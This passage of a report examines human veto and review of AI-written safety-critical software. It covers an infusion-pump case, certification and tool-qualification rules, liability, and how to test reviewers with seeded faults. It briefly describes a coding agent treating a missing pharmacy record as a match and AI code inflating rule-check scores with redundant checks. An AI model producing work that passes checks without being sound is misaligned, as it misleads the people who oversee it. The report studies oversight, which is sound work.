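The most important claim is that a patient never receives more than the prescribed dose. The tests treat the number the nurse types as the prescription, so the engineer tries to disprove the claim by looking for cases where the two differ. The hospitals' records show that the old limit refused 40 entries between 101 and 120 in the past year. After 31 of those refusals, the nurse gave the same total as two infusions, so the dose was intended. After the other nine, the nurse entered a tenth of the original number. The nurse on the review panel recognises that the decimal point had been left out, so that 11.0, for example, was read by the pump as 110.

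The old limit had been catching these errors, although no specification mentioned it. The new software would have delivered nine tenfold overdoses. If it is refused, about 31 patients a year will continue to have two infusions, and the hospitals have no record of this injuring anyone. The engineer rejects the release because the requirement is wrong.

The owner of the specification adds a rule that the pump may start an infusion above 100 millilitres only if the amount matches the pharmacy's record of the prescription. The agent's next version follows the rule when the record is available but treats a missing record as a match. This version fails a hidden test that disconnects the pump from the pharmacy, so the system blocks the release without a veto.

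The third version passes every check, including checks on entries with missing decimal points that the agent has never seen. A second engineer examines it before reading the earlier refusal and also favours release. The first engineer withdraws her refusal, the nurse agrees, and they sign this record.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Request | Raise the maximum dose from 100 to 120 ml |
| View before reading the report | Return for evidence: why did nurses enter doses of 101 to 120 ml? |
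| First version | Passed every check. Rejected for a wrong requirement: nine of 40 entries that the old limit refused had a missing decimal point |
| New requirement | Above 100 ml, the number entered must match the pharmacy's record |
| Second version | Failed a hidden test: it treated a missing record as a match |
| Third version | Passed every check, including 50 power cuts above 100 ml on each model |
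| Decision | Accept with limits: pumps without a pharmacy connection keep the 100 ml maximum, and the software enforces this |
| Residual risk | The pharmacy's record may itself be wrong. The head of patient safety accepts this risk |
| Way back | Restore the old version between infusions only, because it would stop a 120 ml infusion at 100 ml |
| Reason to reopen the decision | Any infusion above 100 ml that differs from the prescription |
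| Signatures | Both engineers, the nurse and the head of patient safety, with the date and the exact build |

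## How the authority to reject fits with certification and law

A certificate permits a company to put a product into use but doesn't require it to. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears an infusion pump, the maker may sell it. If the reviewer later finds that a new version of the software could repeat a dose, the maker can hold that version back without breaching the clearance.

Aircraft manufacturers are also free to reject software that passes every check. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show compliance with US aviation rules. Meeting the standard helps a manufacturer obtain approval but does not oblige it to ship the software.

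In the United States, a medical device maker decides for itself whether a software change needs a new clearance. A change generally needs one only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so many updates reach hospitals without any outside review. The maker's own reviewer may be the last independent person to examine them before release.

Other duties can still force a company to act. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive ordering airlines to correct an unsafe condition, and can require the manufacturer to submit a design change. A reviewer may reject one version of that change, but the manufacturer has to produce another. A customer's contract may set a delivery date, so rejecting the software can cost the company money even though it breaks no safety rule.

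### Refusing on grounds the requirements don't mention

Regulators can refuse a product that meets every detailed requirement. Under section 21.21 of the US certification rules, the FAA must also find that no feature makes an aircraft unsafe for its category. European rules contain a similar condition. If a regulator can refuse a product on that ground, a manufacturer can certainly reject its own.

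IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, also allows for objections that the specification doesn't cover. It defines an anomaly as a departure from what someone expects, whether the expectation comes from a document or from experience. Before release, the maker must document the remaining anomalies and evaluate whether any creates an unacceptable risk. The nurse's objection about spare pumps therefore belongs in the release record, even though the specification doesn't mention spare pumps.

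The law may also cover her objection even if the specification doesn't. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A nurse who moves a drug to a working pump during a power cut isn't even misusing the equipment, and a maker could easily predict this.

Sometimes the written requirement is impossible. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, takes an example from the specification of SysML, a language for describing engineering designs. The example states that a vehicle satisfies a requirement to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. At 27.8 metres per second, that would take a deceleration of

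27.8² ÷ (2 × 10) ≈ 38.6 m/s²,

or about 3.9 times the acceleration due to gravity, which is more than tyres can provide on any road. The example follows the language's rules and contains no explanation of where the 10 metres came from. A reviewer who refused to sign that claim would be relying on physics, and she wouldn't need to find a broken rule.

Her refusal binds only her employer. It doesn't add a requirement to the regulator's list, and the regulator may think she is wrong.

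### Risk classes and independence

Safety standards demand more evidence as the possible harm grows, but each has its own scale. Class A software is the least dangerous kind in a medical device, while Level A software is the most dangerous kind in an aircraft.

| Standard | Used for | Scale, from least to most dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Level E to Level A |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control and protection systems | Safety integrity level 1 to 4 |
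| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity level A to D |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to Class C |

Aircraft software is Level A if its failure could cause a catastrophe. For Level A, DO-178C sets 71 objectives, such as showing that the code matches its requirements, and the manufacturer must meet 30 of them with independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the verification. Level D has 26 objectives, and only two need independence. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, the pump's software would be Class C because a failure could kill a patient.

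Independence in DO-178C mainly means that whoever verifies an item did not develop it. This is narrower than the managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012. DO-178C also allows a tool to do the work of the independent person, so the standard doesn't support a general claim that the verifier must be human.

Two of the other standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, come closer to a veto. Both provide for an assessor to judge whether a system is safe enough, and the assessor may recommend acceptance, acceptance with conditions or rejection. The assessor's independence increases with the danger. ISO 26262 also requires the release record for a vehicle system to include the name and signature of the person responsible for releasing it. A company could build its veto into these steps, but it would have to decide what happens when the assessor recommends rejection and the responsible person wants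 to release the system.

### What still needs qualification when an AI writes the code

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough for a particular job in building or checking software. For aircraft, the requirements are in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the training company AFuzion, explains that a manufacturer needs to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process, unless someone verifies the tool's output.

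*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The rule doesn't assume people are better than tools, but the manufacturer has to show that the tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on what it could get wrong. A tool that writes part of the aircraft's software could introduce an error. A checking tool could only fail to detect one, which is less serious unless the manufacturer uses the tool's result to justify dropping some other check. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the most demanding. For Level A software, the levels apply as follows when nobody verifies the tool's output.

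| What the tool does | Level needed |
|---|---|
| Writes the program | TQL-1 |
| Checks the code, and its verdict also justifies dropping a different check | TQL-4 |
| Checks that the code follows the coding standard | TQL-5 |
| Turns test cases into detailed test procedures | TQL-5 |

If an AI agent writes Level A flight-control software and engineers then review all the code and test it against its requirements, the agent needs no qualification, because the engineers would find its errors the same way they would find a human programmer's. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, took this position in a paper for a September 2026 conference. It said that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output, but that a tool whose unverified output matters to safety should have a level of qualification that matches the risk.

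If a second AI writes the test procedures and engineers review every test, that AI also needs no qualification. An ordinary program that runs the tests and reports which ones passed needs qualification if nobody rechecks its results, because it could report a pass for a test that failed. If the manufacturer replaces the engineers' code review with an AI reviewer, the AI reviewer needs qualification too. The builder can stay unqualified only because the manufacturer has good reason to trust whatever checks the builder's output.

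Fully verifying an AI builder's output shifts the burden of qualification from the builder to the checking tools. It may also require a lot of human work, since reviewing 100,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 500 hours. A reviewer who signs a release of that size after four hours has not fully verified it, so her signature would be a poor reason to exempt the builder from qualification.

Qualifying an AI checker is likely to be difficult. TQL-4 requires the tool's developer to describe everything the tool does and verify that it works as described. That is practical for a program that looks for 50 known error patterns, but nobody has such a description of a large language model. Pothon notes that a manufacturer without enough information for TQL-4 can still qualify a tool at TQL-5 and limit its use to the objectives it directly checks. A manufacturer that did this with an AI reviewer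 would have to keep its other checks.

ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of working slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, raises similar problems. An AI tool gives probabilistic results, and its users may be unable to estimate how often it misses errors or explain how it reached a verdict. The slides conclude that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. If the model is hosted, its supplier may also replace it, which would make the evidence about the old version irrelevant.

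The standards are beginning to change. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If regulators accept a way of qualifying AI checkers, the requirement for a person at this step could disappear. That would remove the justification for a veto that exists only because the tools are unqualified, but not for one based on ownership of the requirement.

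### What regulators have said about AI-written code

Most official guidance on AI and safety concerns AI that runs inside a product, such as a camera system that recognises a runway. An AI agent that writes ordinary code raises a different problem, because the finished program may contain no AI. The same code for the pump's dose calculation behaves identically whether a person or a model wrote it.

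The FAA's existing software rules apply regardless of who wrote the code. In slides on its plans for AI, the FAA (2024) described AI as an engineering tool and said that applicants must still demonstrate software development assurance. The DO-178C software standard is much older than coding agents. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one to 2011.

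*BWB and AI* (2026), an analysis of AI-generated aircraft designs by the consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule for assessing such designs. JDA expects the FAA to treat the AI's output as design data that must meet existing requirements, not as a substitute for engineering judgement. This is an outsider's view and concerns whole aircraft designs, but the same approach would suit software.

The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers the agency's own employees and contractors. A policy from its parent department, DOT (2026), governs how the department uses AI. Neither is a rule for manufacturers who want to put AI-written code into an aircraft, although their titles could be misread that way.

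EASA has said more about AI tools, though mostly in general terms. Its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover AI systems that learn from data. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the agency left generative AI for a later extension. In June, EASA consulted on wider guidance that includes operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate line of work. The September statement about verified output is therefore the clearest guide to EASA's view of AI-written code, but it is a paragraph in a conference paper, not a binding rule.

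The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also concerns AI functions inside the product. The agency doesn't appear to have issued separate requirements for device code written by an AI. Its quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require makers to validate the software they use in their quality systems in proportion to the risk. A pump maker that relies on an AI verifier's verdicts would probably have to validate the verifier for that use.

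Under NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, projects must verify automatically generated code to the same standards as handwritten code, validate the tools that generate it, and define the limits of its use. NASA wrote these rules for conventional code generators in 2022, before coding agents existed, but they would fit an AI agent reasonably well.

Individual projects can be more cautious. Aviary, NASA's open-source software for designing aircraft, accepts AI-written contributions if the contributor discloses them. Its policy recommends limited use on small tasks because extensive use has produced large, fragmented code that is hard to maintain, but this advice may change as models improve. Aviary doesn't control aircraft in flight, so its policy doesn't show what NASA would accept in flight software. US Department of Defense guidance on AI code generation also puts assurance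 and traceability ahead of speed or full automation.

### A better score without safer code

Compliance with a coding standard is one of the easiest things to check automatically, but a study from the car industry illustrates how misleading the result can be. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the researchers built for engineers at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. They work for AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, which hosts the assistant, so they have some interest in its success.

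The AI assistant has separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code. The assistant can call the verification tool, and the engineer can also run it on any code at any time. The researchers reason that a check isn't reliable if the assistant can skip it.

One study compared AI-written code with human code using 822 functions (small units of a program) from AUMOVIO's production software, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro and three versions of Qwen3-32B wrote new versions of each function from its description and requirements. Simple pattern-matching programs then counted breaches of rules inspired by the automotive standards MISRA and AUTOSAR.

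| Average breaches per function | Best AI result | Human production code |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding rules | 1.22 | 2.45 |
| C, architecture rules | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| C++, coding rules | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| C++, architecture rules | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In C, every AI model's code scored better than the engineers' production code. When the researchers read the programs, they found that the AI had added many defensive checks. For example, it tested whether a piece of data existed before using it, even where another part of the program already guaranteed that it did. The engineers often left out the repeated check, and the pattern matcher counted each omission as a breach because it analyzed only one function at a time.

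The extra checks raised the AI's score without making the code safer. They can even do some harm in a car's small computers, because they use memory and make the program's running time harder to predict. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the human code had fewer rule violations than any AI version.

Zinovyeva and colleagues did not test whether any of the generated functions worked or even compiled. They based their explanation for the better C scores on reading the code, and did not remove the extra checks to measure the effect. Their explanation is still enough to show that a lower count of breaches doesn't establish safety. The pump's agent could add a defensive check to every function and still save the running total only every 10 millilitres.

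Nine engineers also used the assistant on their own work for two weeks. Verification got four of the ten votes for most-used tool, and generating and editing got three each. Some engineers ran verification on code that people had written. Five said the generated code followed the rules most of the time, and one said it always did. The engineers evidently did not take the good scores as proof. They were a small group of volunteers reporting on themselves, and the study did not record how much AI-written code they kept.

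### Whether a veto can excuse weaker checks

A human reviewer's assessment of a release can count as evidence that it is safe, together with a record of what she examined and some measurement of how often she finds faults like the ones that matter. Her standing right to refuse the release is not evidence of its safety. EASA's conference paper likewise says that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

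A company also should not drop a test because a person will look at the software afterwards. Pothon describes a main principle of DO-178C as using several filters, each of which may catch errors that the others miss. If a manufacturer wants to use a tool's results to justify removing a different filter, the tool must meet stricter qualification requirements at the two levels where software failure is most dangerous. It would be strange to accept a person's judgment for the same purpose without evidence that it is reliable.

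Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 changes to the pump contain a dose fault, that an automated test misses 10% of those faults, and that the reviewer misses 30%, independently of the test. With both in place, three faults escape. If the company drops the test, 30 escape. To get back to three, the reviewer would have to cut her miss rate from 30% to 3%, and having a veto would not by itself make her that accurate.

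The safest arrangement is to make the automated checks as strong as they would need to be if nobody reviewed the software, and then add human review.

### Recording a refusal in an assurance case

Companies in several safety-critical industries use an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence, to explain why a system is safe. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developer usually reviews its own case first, and the certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The authority looks for major flaws in the reasoning and weaknesses in the evidence.

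A reviewer's refusal fits into this argument as a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines a defeater as anything that weakens or invalidates a claim about the system's safety. In the paper's example, possible unexpected turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a supported argument that a claim is wrong. For example, a scale showing that the pump delivered 107 millilitres when 100 were prescribed would rebut the claim that patients never receive too much. An undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the argument for a claim. If every power-cut test took its total from the pump's memory, the tests would only weakly support that claim, even if it were true.

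The distinction helps the reviewer because she can raise an undercutting defeater without proving that the software is dangerous. Boisjoly's objection to launching Challenger was of this kind.

Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a card. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 things that a good record should contain, including who raised the doubt, which component it affects, how the developer answered it and what risk remains. For the spare pumps, a shortened version might look like this:

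| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | After an interruption, the patient receives no more than the prescribed dose |
| Defeater | The tests restarted the same pump each time, but nurses sometimes move the drug to a spare one |
| Raised by | The nurse on the review panel, before release |
| Proposed answer | A spare pump asks for the volume already delivered before it starts |
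| Evidence needed | A scale weighs the total dose after 50 changes of pump |
| Risk that would remain | A nurse could enter the wrong volume |
| Status | Open, so the release stays blocked |

The company can close this card by changing the software and producing the evidence, or by showing that the nurse was mistaken about how wards work. It can also narrow the claim, perhaps by fitting the pumps with batteries so that nobody needs a spare during a power cut. Alternatively, a named person can accept the remaining risk and give reasons. A late release is not a valid reason to delete the card, and Gohar and colleagues want the record to preserve rejected arguments as well as accepted ones.

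Their cards have had only an initial trial on two example systems, and nobody has yet tested whether they improve safety decisions. A more basic problem is the size of assurance cases. Yu and colleagues note that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, which can lead reviewers to focus on presentation. They asked four language models to review assurance cases instead. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others or gave advice too general to use, so human reviewers still had to refine the results. The newest of those models dates from 2025, and current ones may do better.

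### Officials who accept the risk

US government agencies have long had an official who can refuse a computer system after all assessments are complete. Under the Risk Management Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an authorising official decides whether an agency may operate a system. The official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and can then authorise the system, with conditions if necessary, or deny authorisation.

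Assistants may prepare the decision, but the official can't delegate the acceptance of risk. By signing, she formally takes responsibility for operating the system at that level of risk. The framework therefore lets her refuse a system with good results or accept one with known weaknesses. The pump's reviewer can only refuse, while the company's accountable executive can accept a system with known weaknesses.

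NIST says that authorising officials typically oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. That gives them a good understanding of the consequences of a refusal, but it also exposes them to the pressure that the Columbia board wanted to remove from NASA's technical reviewers. Their authorisation covers security and privacy, but doesn't show that a system calculates doses correctly.

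A Defense Department and MITRE framework applies similar ideas to systems that contain AI. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) accept that no system is free of risk and ask whether the known risks that remain are acceptable for the system's mission. They also take into account uncertainty about the risks. They consider a system assured only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the safety argument and have accepted it, so test results alone are not enough.

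The department has meanwhile tried to speed up approval. In spring 2025 it launched the Software Fast Track initiative, under which suppliers provide lists of their software's components and independent security assessments. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, described a process in which AI tools review this material without waiting for a person, and the software receives a provisional authorisation if the material meets the requirements. In September 2025 the department announced a new approach to cybersecurity risk that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring.

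Faster reviews could improve security, because an approval that takes a year also delays repairs. The effect on the official's authority depends on what happens when the AI tools find nothing wrong. If she receives the result and must approve the software before it is used, she still has a veto. If the software is authorised automatically, she can only withdraw authorisation later, when the software may already be in use. Automatic authorisation may be good enough for an office scheduling tool, but it would be a poor model for software that controls a weapon or a pump.

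### Whether the EU AI Act requires a veto

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, interrupt the system, and decide not to use it.

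Most of the powers in Article 14 are powers to override or halt a system in operation. The right not to use the system is closer to a veto, but it belongs to whoever oversees the system in a hospital or a control room. Article 14 doesn't give an engineer at the manufacturer a right to stop a release.

The Act also doesn't seem to cover ordinary software merely because an AI wrote it. It defines an AI system partly by the system's ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate an output. Pump software that subtracts the delivered volume from the prescribed volume follows fixed instructions, so it doesn't infer anything in this sense.

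One of the Act's introductory passages says that the definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone defined. An AI defined some of the pump's rules, so someone could argue that the Act covers AI-written software. That argument looks weak, because the passage only explains the definition, and the finished program still lacks the ability to infer.

The coding agent is an AI system, but writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the agent isn't a component of the pump. If the pump contained a model that adjusted the dose based on the patient's heart rate, Article 14 would probably apply to the pump, whoever wrote the rest of the code. The list also includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so an AI system that protects a power grid could be covered.

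The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Aviation follows a separate route. The Act amended the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* assign the agency to respond to the Act's high-risk requirements with aviation rules.

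A pump maker whose product contains no AI can't rely on the AI Act to establish its reviewer's authority. It has to write that authority into its own quality procedures, where an auditor can check that people follow them.

### Liability for releasing or refusing

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This test is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the defective code.

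Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A pump maker could therefore be liable for releasing a faulty repair, and also for rejecting a repair and leaving patients on an old version that repeats doses.

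When a reviewer refuses an update, the old version isn't defective merely because a better one exists, as the directive explicitly states. But if the old version lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, the reviewer's good reasons for rejecting its replacement won't protect the company from a claim about the old one. This is another reason to warn wards and settle a disputed refusal quickly.

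Passing every automated check is not a defence. A court must consider the relevant safety requirements, but the test is whether the product was as safe as people could expect. If the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts this. If the product complied, this presumption does not apply, but the court can still find it defective.

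The reviewer's written objection could become important evidence. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. The manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That argument would be hard to sustain if its own reviewer had described the danger before release and a manager had overruled her.

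If a reviewer's objection goes unrecorded, patients lose the benefit of it and the company is probably worse off too, although some managers may conclude that it is safer to write nothing down. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. A record showing that someone tested the reviewer's concern and found it groundless would also help the company's case.

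US law is less uniform. Meeting a safety regulation is usually evidence in the manufacturer's favour but not a complete defence. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices that went through the FDA's full premarket approval. Most infusion pumps reach the market through a less demanding route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the court had declined to give devices cleared that way the same protection. A pump maker therefore can't assume that FDA clearance will protect it from these claims.

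Much less is known about the personal liability of whoever approves or refuses a release. The EU directive places liability on manufacturers and certain other businesses, and leaves employees' liability to national law. Employers usually bear the cost of their employees' ordinary mistakes. Prosecutors can still pursue individuals for dishonesty. After the 737 MAX crashes, they charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with misleading the FAA about the flight-control software, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. That case concerned what he told a regulator, so it is little guide to the liability of someone who approves software in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

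No court appears to have decided who is personally responsible when AI-written software passes every check, a reviewer approves it, and it then kills someone. US aviation law and the EU's whistleblower directive prohibit retaliation against people who report certain breaches, but they may not protect an engineer who rejects software that breaks no rule. Her employer can fill part of that gap by stating in her contract, before any dispute arises, that refusing in good faith is part of her job and that she won't be penalized for the delay.

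## Testing whether the authority works in practice

A pump maker can write the reviewer's right to refuse software into her contract, and an auditor can confirm that she signs every release, but neither shows that she would stop a dangerous one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people often can't.

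His evidence comes from research on people who work with automated advice. They often follow wrong advice, as the automation-bias experiments found, but they also overrule correct advice. Explanations don't reliably help them tell which advice is correct. A rule that lets officials override an algorithm can therefore leave the algorithm's mistakes uncorrected and introduce new ones.

Green also argues that an oversight requirement can make a flawed system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret. The court expected judges to exercise their own discretion. If a system like this does harm, people may blame the official who used it instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it. A pump maker's manager could defend releasing poorly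 tested software by saying that an engineer reviews it, then blame her for missing a fault.

A test can show whether this reviewer, with her four hours and her scale readings, catches the faults that matter. Green wants experiments before an agency adopts a system and monitoring afterwards. But he also argues that even effective oversight could legitimise a system that nobody should use, and measuring how many faults she catches can't show whether the system should be used. Managers might even respond to a good score by sending her worse software.

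### Six indicators and how people can game them

Ghanem lists conditions for effective human review and gives an indicator for each. The pump maker could use several of these indicators and add two more, one for the cost of refusals and one for what happens to them afterwards.

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded faults | Whether the reviewer finds known defects | Plant easy faults, or warn her that a test is coming |
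| False-rejection rate | How often she stops sound software | Call every disputed rejection correct, or approve anything doubtful |
| Refusals compared with the known defect rate | Whether she refuses about as often as she should | Reject a few harmless changes to meet a quota |
| Review time | Whether she had time to examine the release | Leave the file open while doing something else |
| Share of judgements recorded before the verdict | Whether she formed her own view | Paste the same vague note into every record |
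| Refusals later overruled | Whether her refusals are sound, and whether they hold | Press her to withdraw a refusal, so that nobody has to overrule it |

The catch rate is the most direct measure, but a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The test must therefore include sound releases as well as faulty ones, and a rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer's reason identifies the planted fault.

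It is hard to decide which releases are sound. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents and agreed only moderately about which were risky. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. If another reviewer's opinion decides whether a rejection was false, the false-rejection rate may partly measure differences in temperament between reviewers. The pump maker could instead run the test with old releases that have a long, clean record on the wards, or with faults it can confirm using a scale.

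Review time can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source projects, using 11,429 reviews from 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median time from the opening of a change to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This was probably because changes spent longer waiting in a queue, but a manager who saw only the times might conclude that reviewers had become more careful.

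The reviewers may have been right to approve more, because the agents received updates during the study and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. However, the reviewers who became most lenient also tended to cut their comments the most. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall. The pump maker should record how long the reviewer spends on a release separately from how long the release waits.

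A test of human review should measure what reviewers find rather than ask how carefully they checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when it caused a visible failure. When the code passed the checks despite the defect, they often missed it and remained confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. The pump's reviewer is there to catch defects that pass the checks, so her confidence and the number of checks she runs are weak evidence of her value.

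### How much data the company needs

Suppose 1% of the changes that reach the reviewer are defective and she catches 70% of those. The chance that any one change is defective and she catches it is 0.7%. If her decisions are independent and she never rejects sound software, the chance that she refuses none of 500 changes is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.70)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

A run of 500 approvals therefore strongly suggests that she is rubber-stamping. If she also wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, as in the earlier cost example, such a run would be almost impossible.

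The 3% is the chance that a good reviewer would produce this record, not the chance that this reviewer is good. Suppose her manager was 80% sure at first that she catches 70% of defects, and thought the only other possibility was that she approves everything. After 500 approvals, he should still think there is about an 11% chance that she is a good reviewer.

Ghanem says that if a machine has a measured error rate above zero, someone who never overrides it is not reviewing. That rule is too strict for short records. If 1% of changes are defective, a reviewer who catches 70% of defects would refuse none of 50 changes about 70% of the time. The same is true of 500 changes if only 0.1% are defective. A reviewer may also raise problems informally and have the builder fix them before she makes a decision. The record should count those interventions, or the company may wrongly conclude that an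 effective reviewer isn't reviewing.

A seeded test is better evidence, but strong claims need many faults. If a reviewer misses 5% of seeded faults, the chance that she catches all of n is 0.95ⁿ. For this to fall below 5%, n must be at least 59, since

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

If a reviewer catches all 59 faults in a test, the result shows, at 95% confidence, that her miss rate is below 5%. If she misses one, the test needs 93 faults to show the same thing. Even a reviewer who misses only 1% of faults would catch all 59 just 55% of the time.

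At one fault per release and four hours per review, 59 faults would take 236 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of the reviewer's time. If only one release in ten were a test, she would need more than two years to see them all, and the company would probably have changed its AI builder by then. Exercises limited to the code that calculates doses would be quicker, but she would then know where to look.

Most companies should start by testing whether a reviewer catches most faults or very few. If she catches 42 of 60 faults, her true rate is probably between 57% and 80%. That range is too wide to compare her with a slightly better colleague, but it easily distinguishes her from someone who catches 10%.

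### Planting faults that resemble real ones

A reviewer could find every small planted error, such as a reversed comparison, and still miss an AI builder's misreading of the specification. In the pump program, for example, the builder confused the saved volume with the delivered volume.

Real defects from the company's history are a good source of faults to plant. The pump maker could restore the program that saves its total every 10 millilitres, along with the tests it passed. It could also delete the clause about spare pumps from the specification to see whether the reviewer notices the omission. Every planted fault should pass all the automated checks, since faults the checks catch never reach her.

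*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, starts from a verified reference and introduces a single known error. It then compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit the work. If the pump's reviewer finds a fault only when told to look for errors, she has the skill but isn't using it in ordinary reviews. She may need more time or a different procedure, but further training is unlikely to help.

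Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how many real problems people detect, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Ghanem would keep the faults secret and change them regularly, partly because anyone who learns what they are can prepare for them.

The company also needs to learn from faults that nobody planted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people reviewed each AI-generated output, how severe its defects were, and whether those defects were found during review, before production or afterwards. Keeping these records for a random sample of pump releases would reveal kinds of fault that the test designers hadn't imagined, but not defects that nobody ever discovers.

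A test must not put a dangerous program on the wards. Airport security offers a good model: according to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, so nobody has to carry a weapon through the checkpoint. The pump maker can keep its faults equally harmless:

1. Plant each fault in a separate copy of the release and sign it with a test key that real pumps reject. The reviewer shouldn't be able to see which key the copy uses.
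2. Ask someone outside the project to keep the list of faulty builds, and block them in the deployment system whatever the reviewer decides.
3. Tell the reviewer the result as soon as she has decided, then remove the copy from anywhere the builder agent could reuse it.
4. Check that the build going to the wards isn't on the list.

The reviewer should know that some releases are tests, but not which ones. Time for the tests also needs to be set aside in her schedule, or patients will wait longer for real repairs.

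### Approving every change or auditing a sample

Ghanem predicts that when there are many changes, auditing a sample would catch more problems than having a person approve each one. This can be true only if approving each change catches very few problems. Suppose the pump's reviewer receives 20 releases in a week and has 20 hours to review them. If she examines five at random for four hours each and catches 70% of their defects, she finds 17.5% of all the defects. She would find more by spending an hour on each release if she caught over 17.5% of defects at that speed.

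The older study of inspection speed suggests that the two methods might find about the same number of defects, because inspectors found roughly six errors an hour whether they read quickly or slowly. Sampling would then have the advantage of tiring reviewers less. But an audit after release may find a defect only after patients have received the wrong dose, so it isn't as safe even if it finds as many defects.

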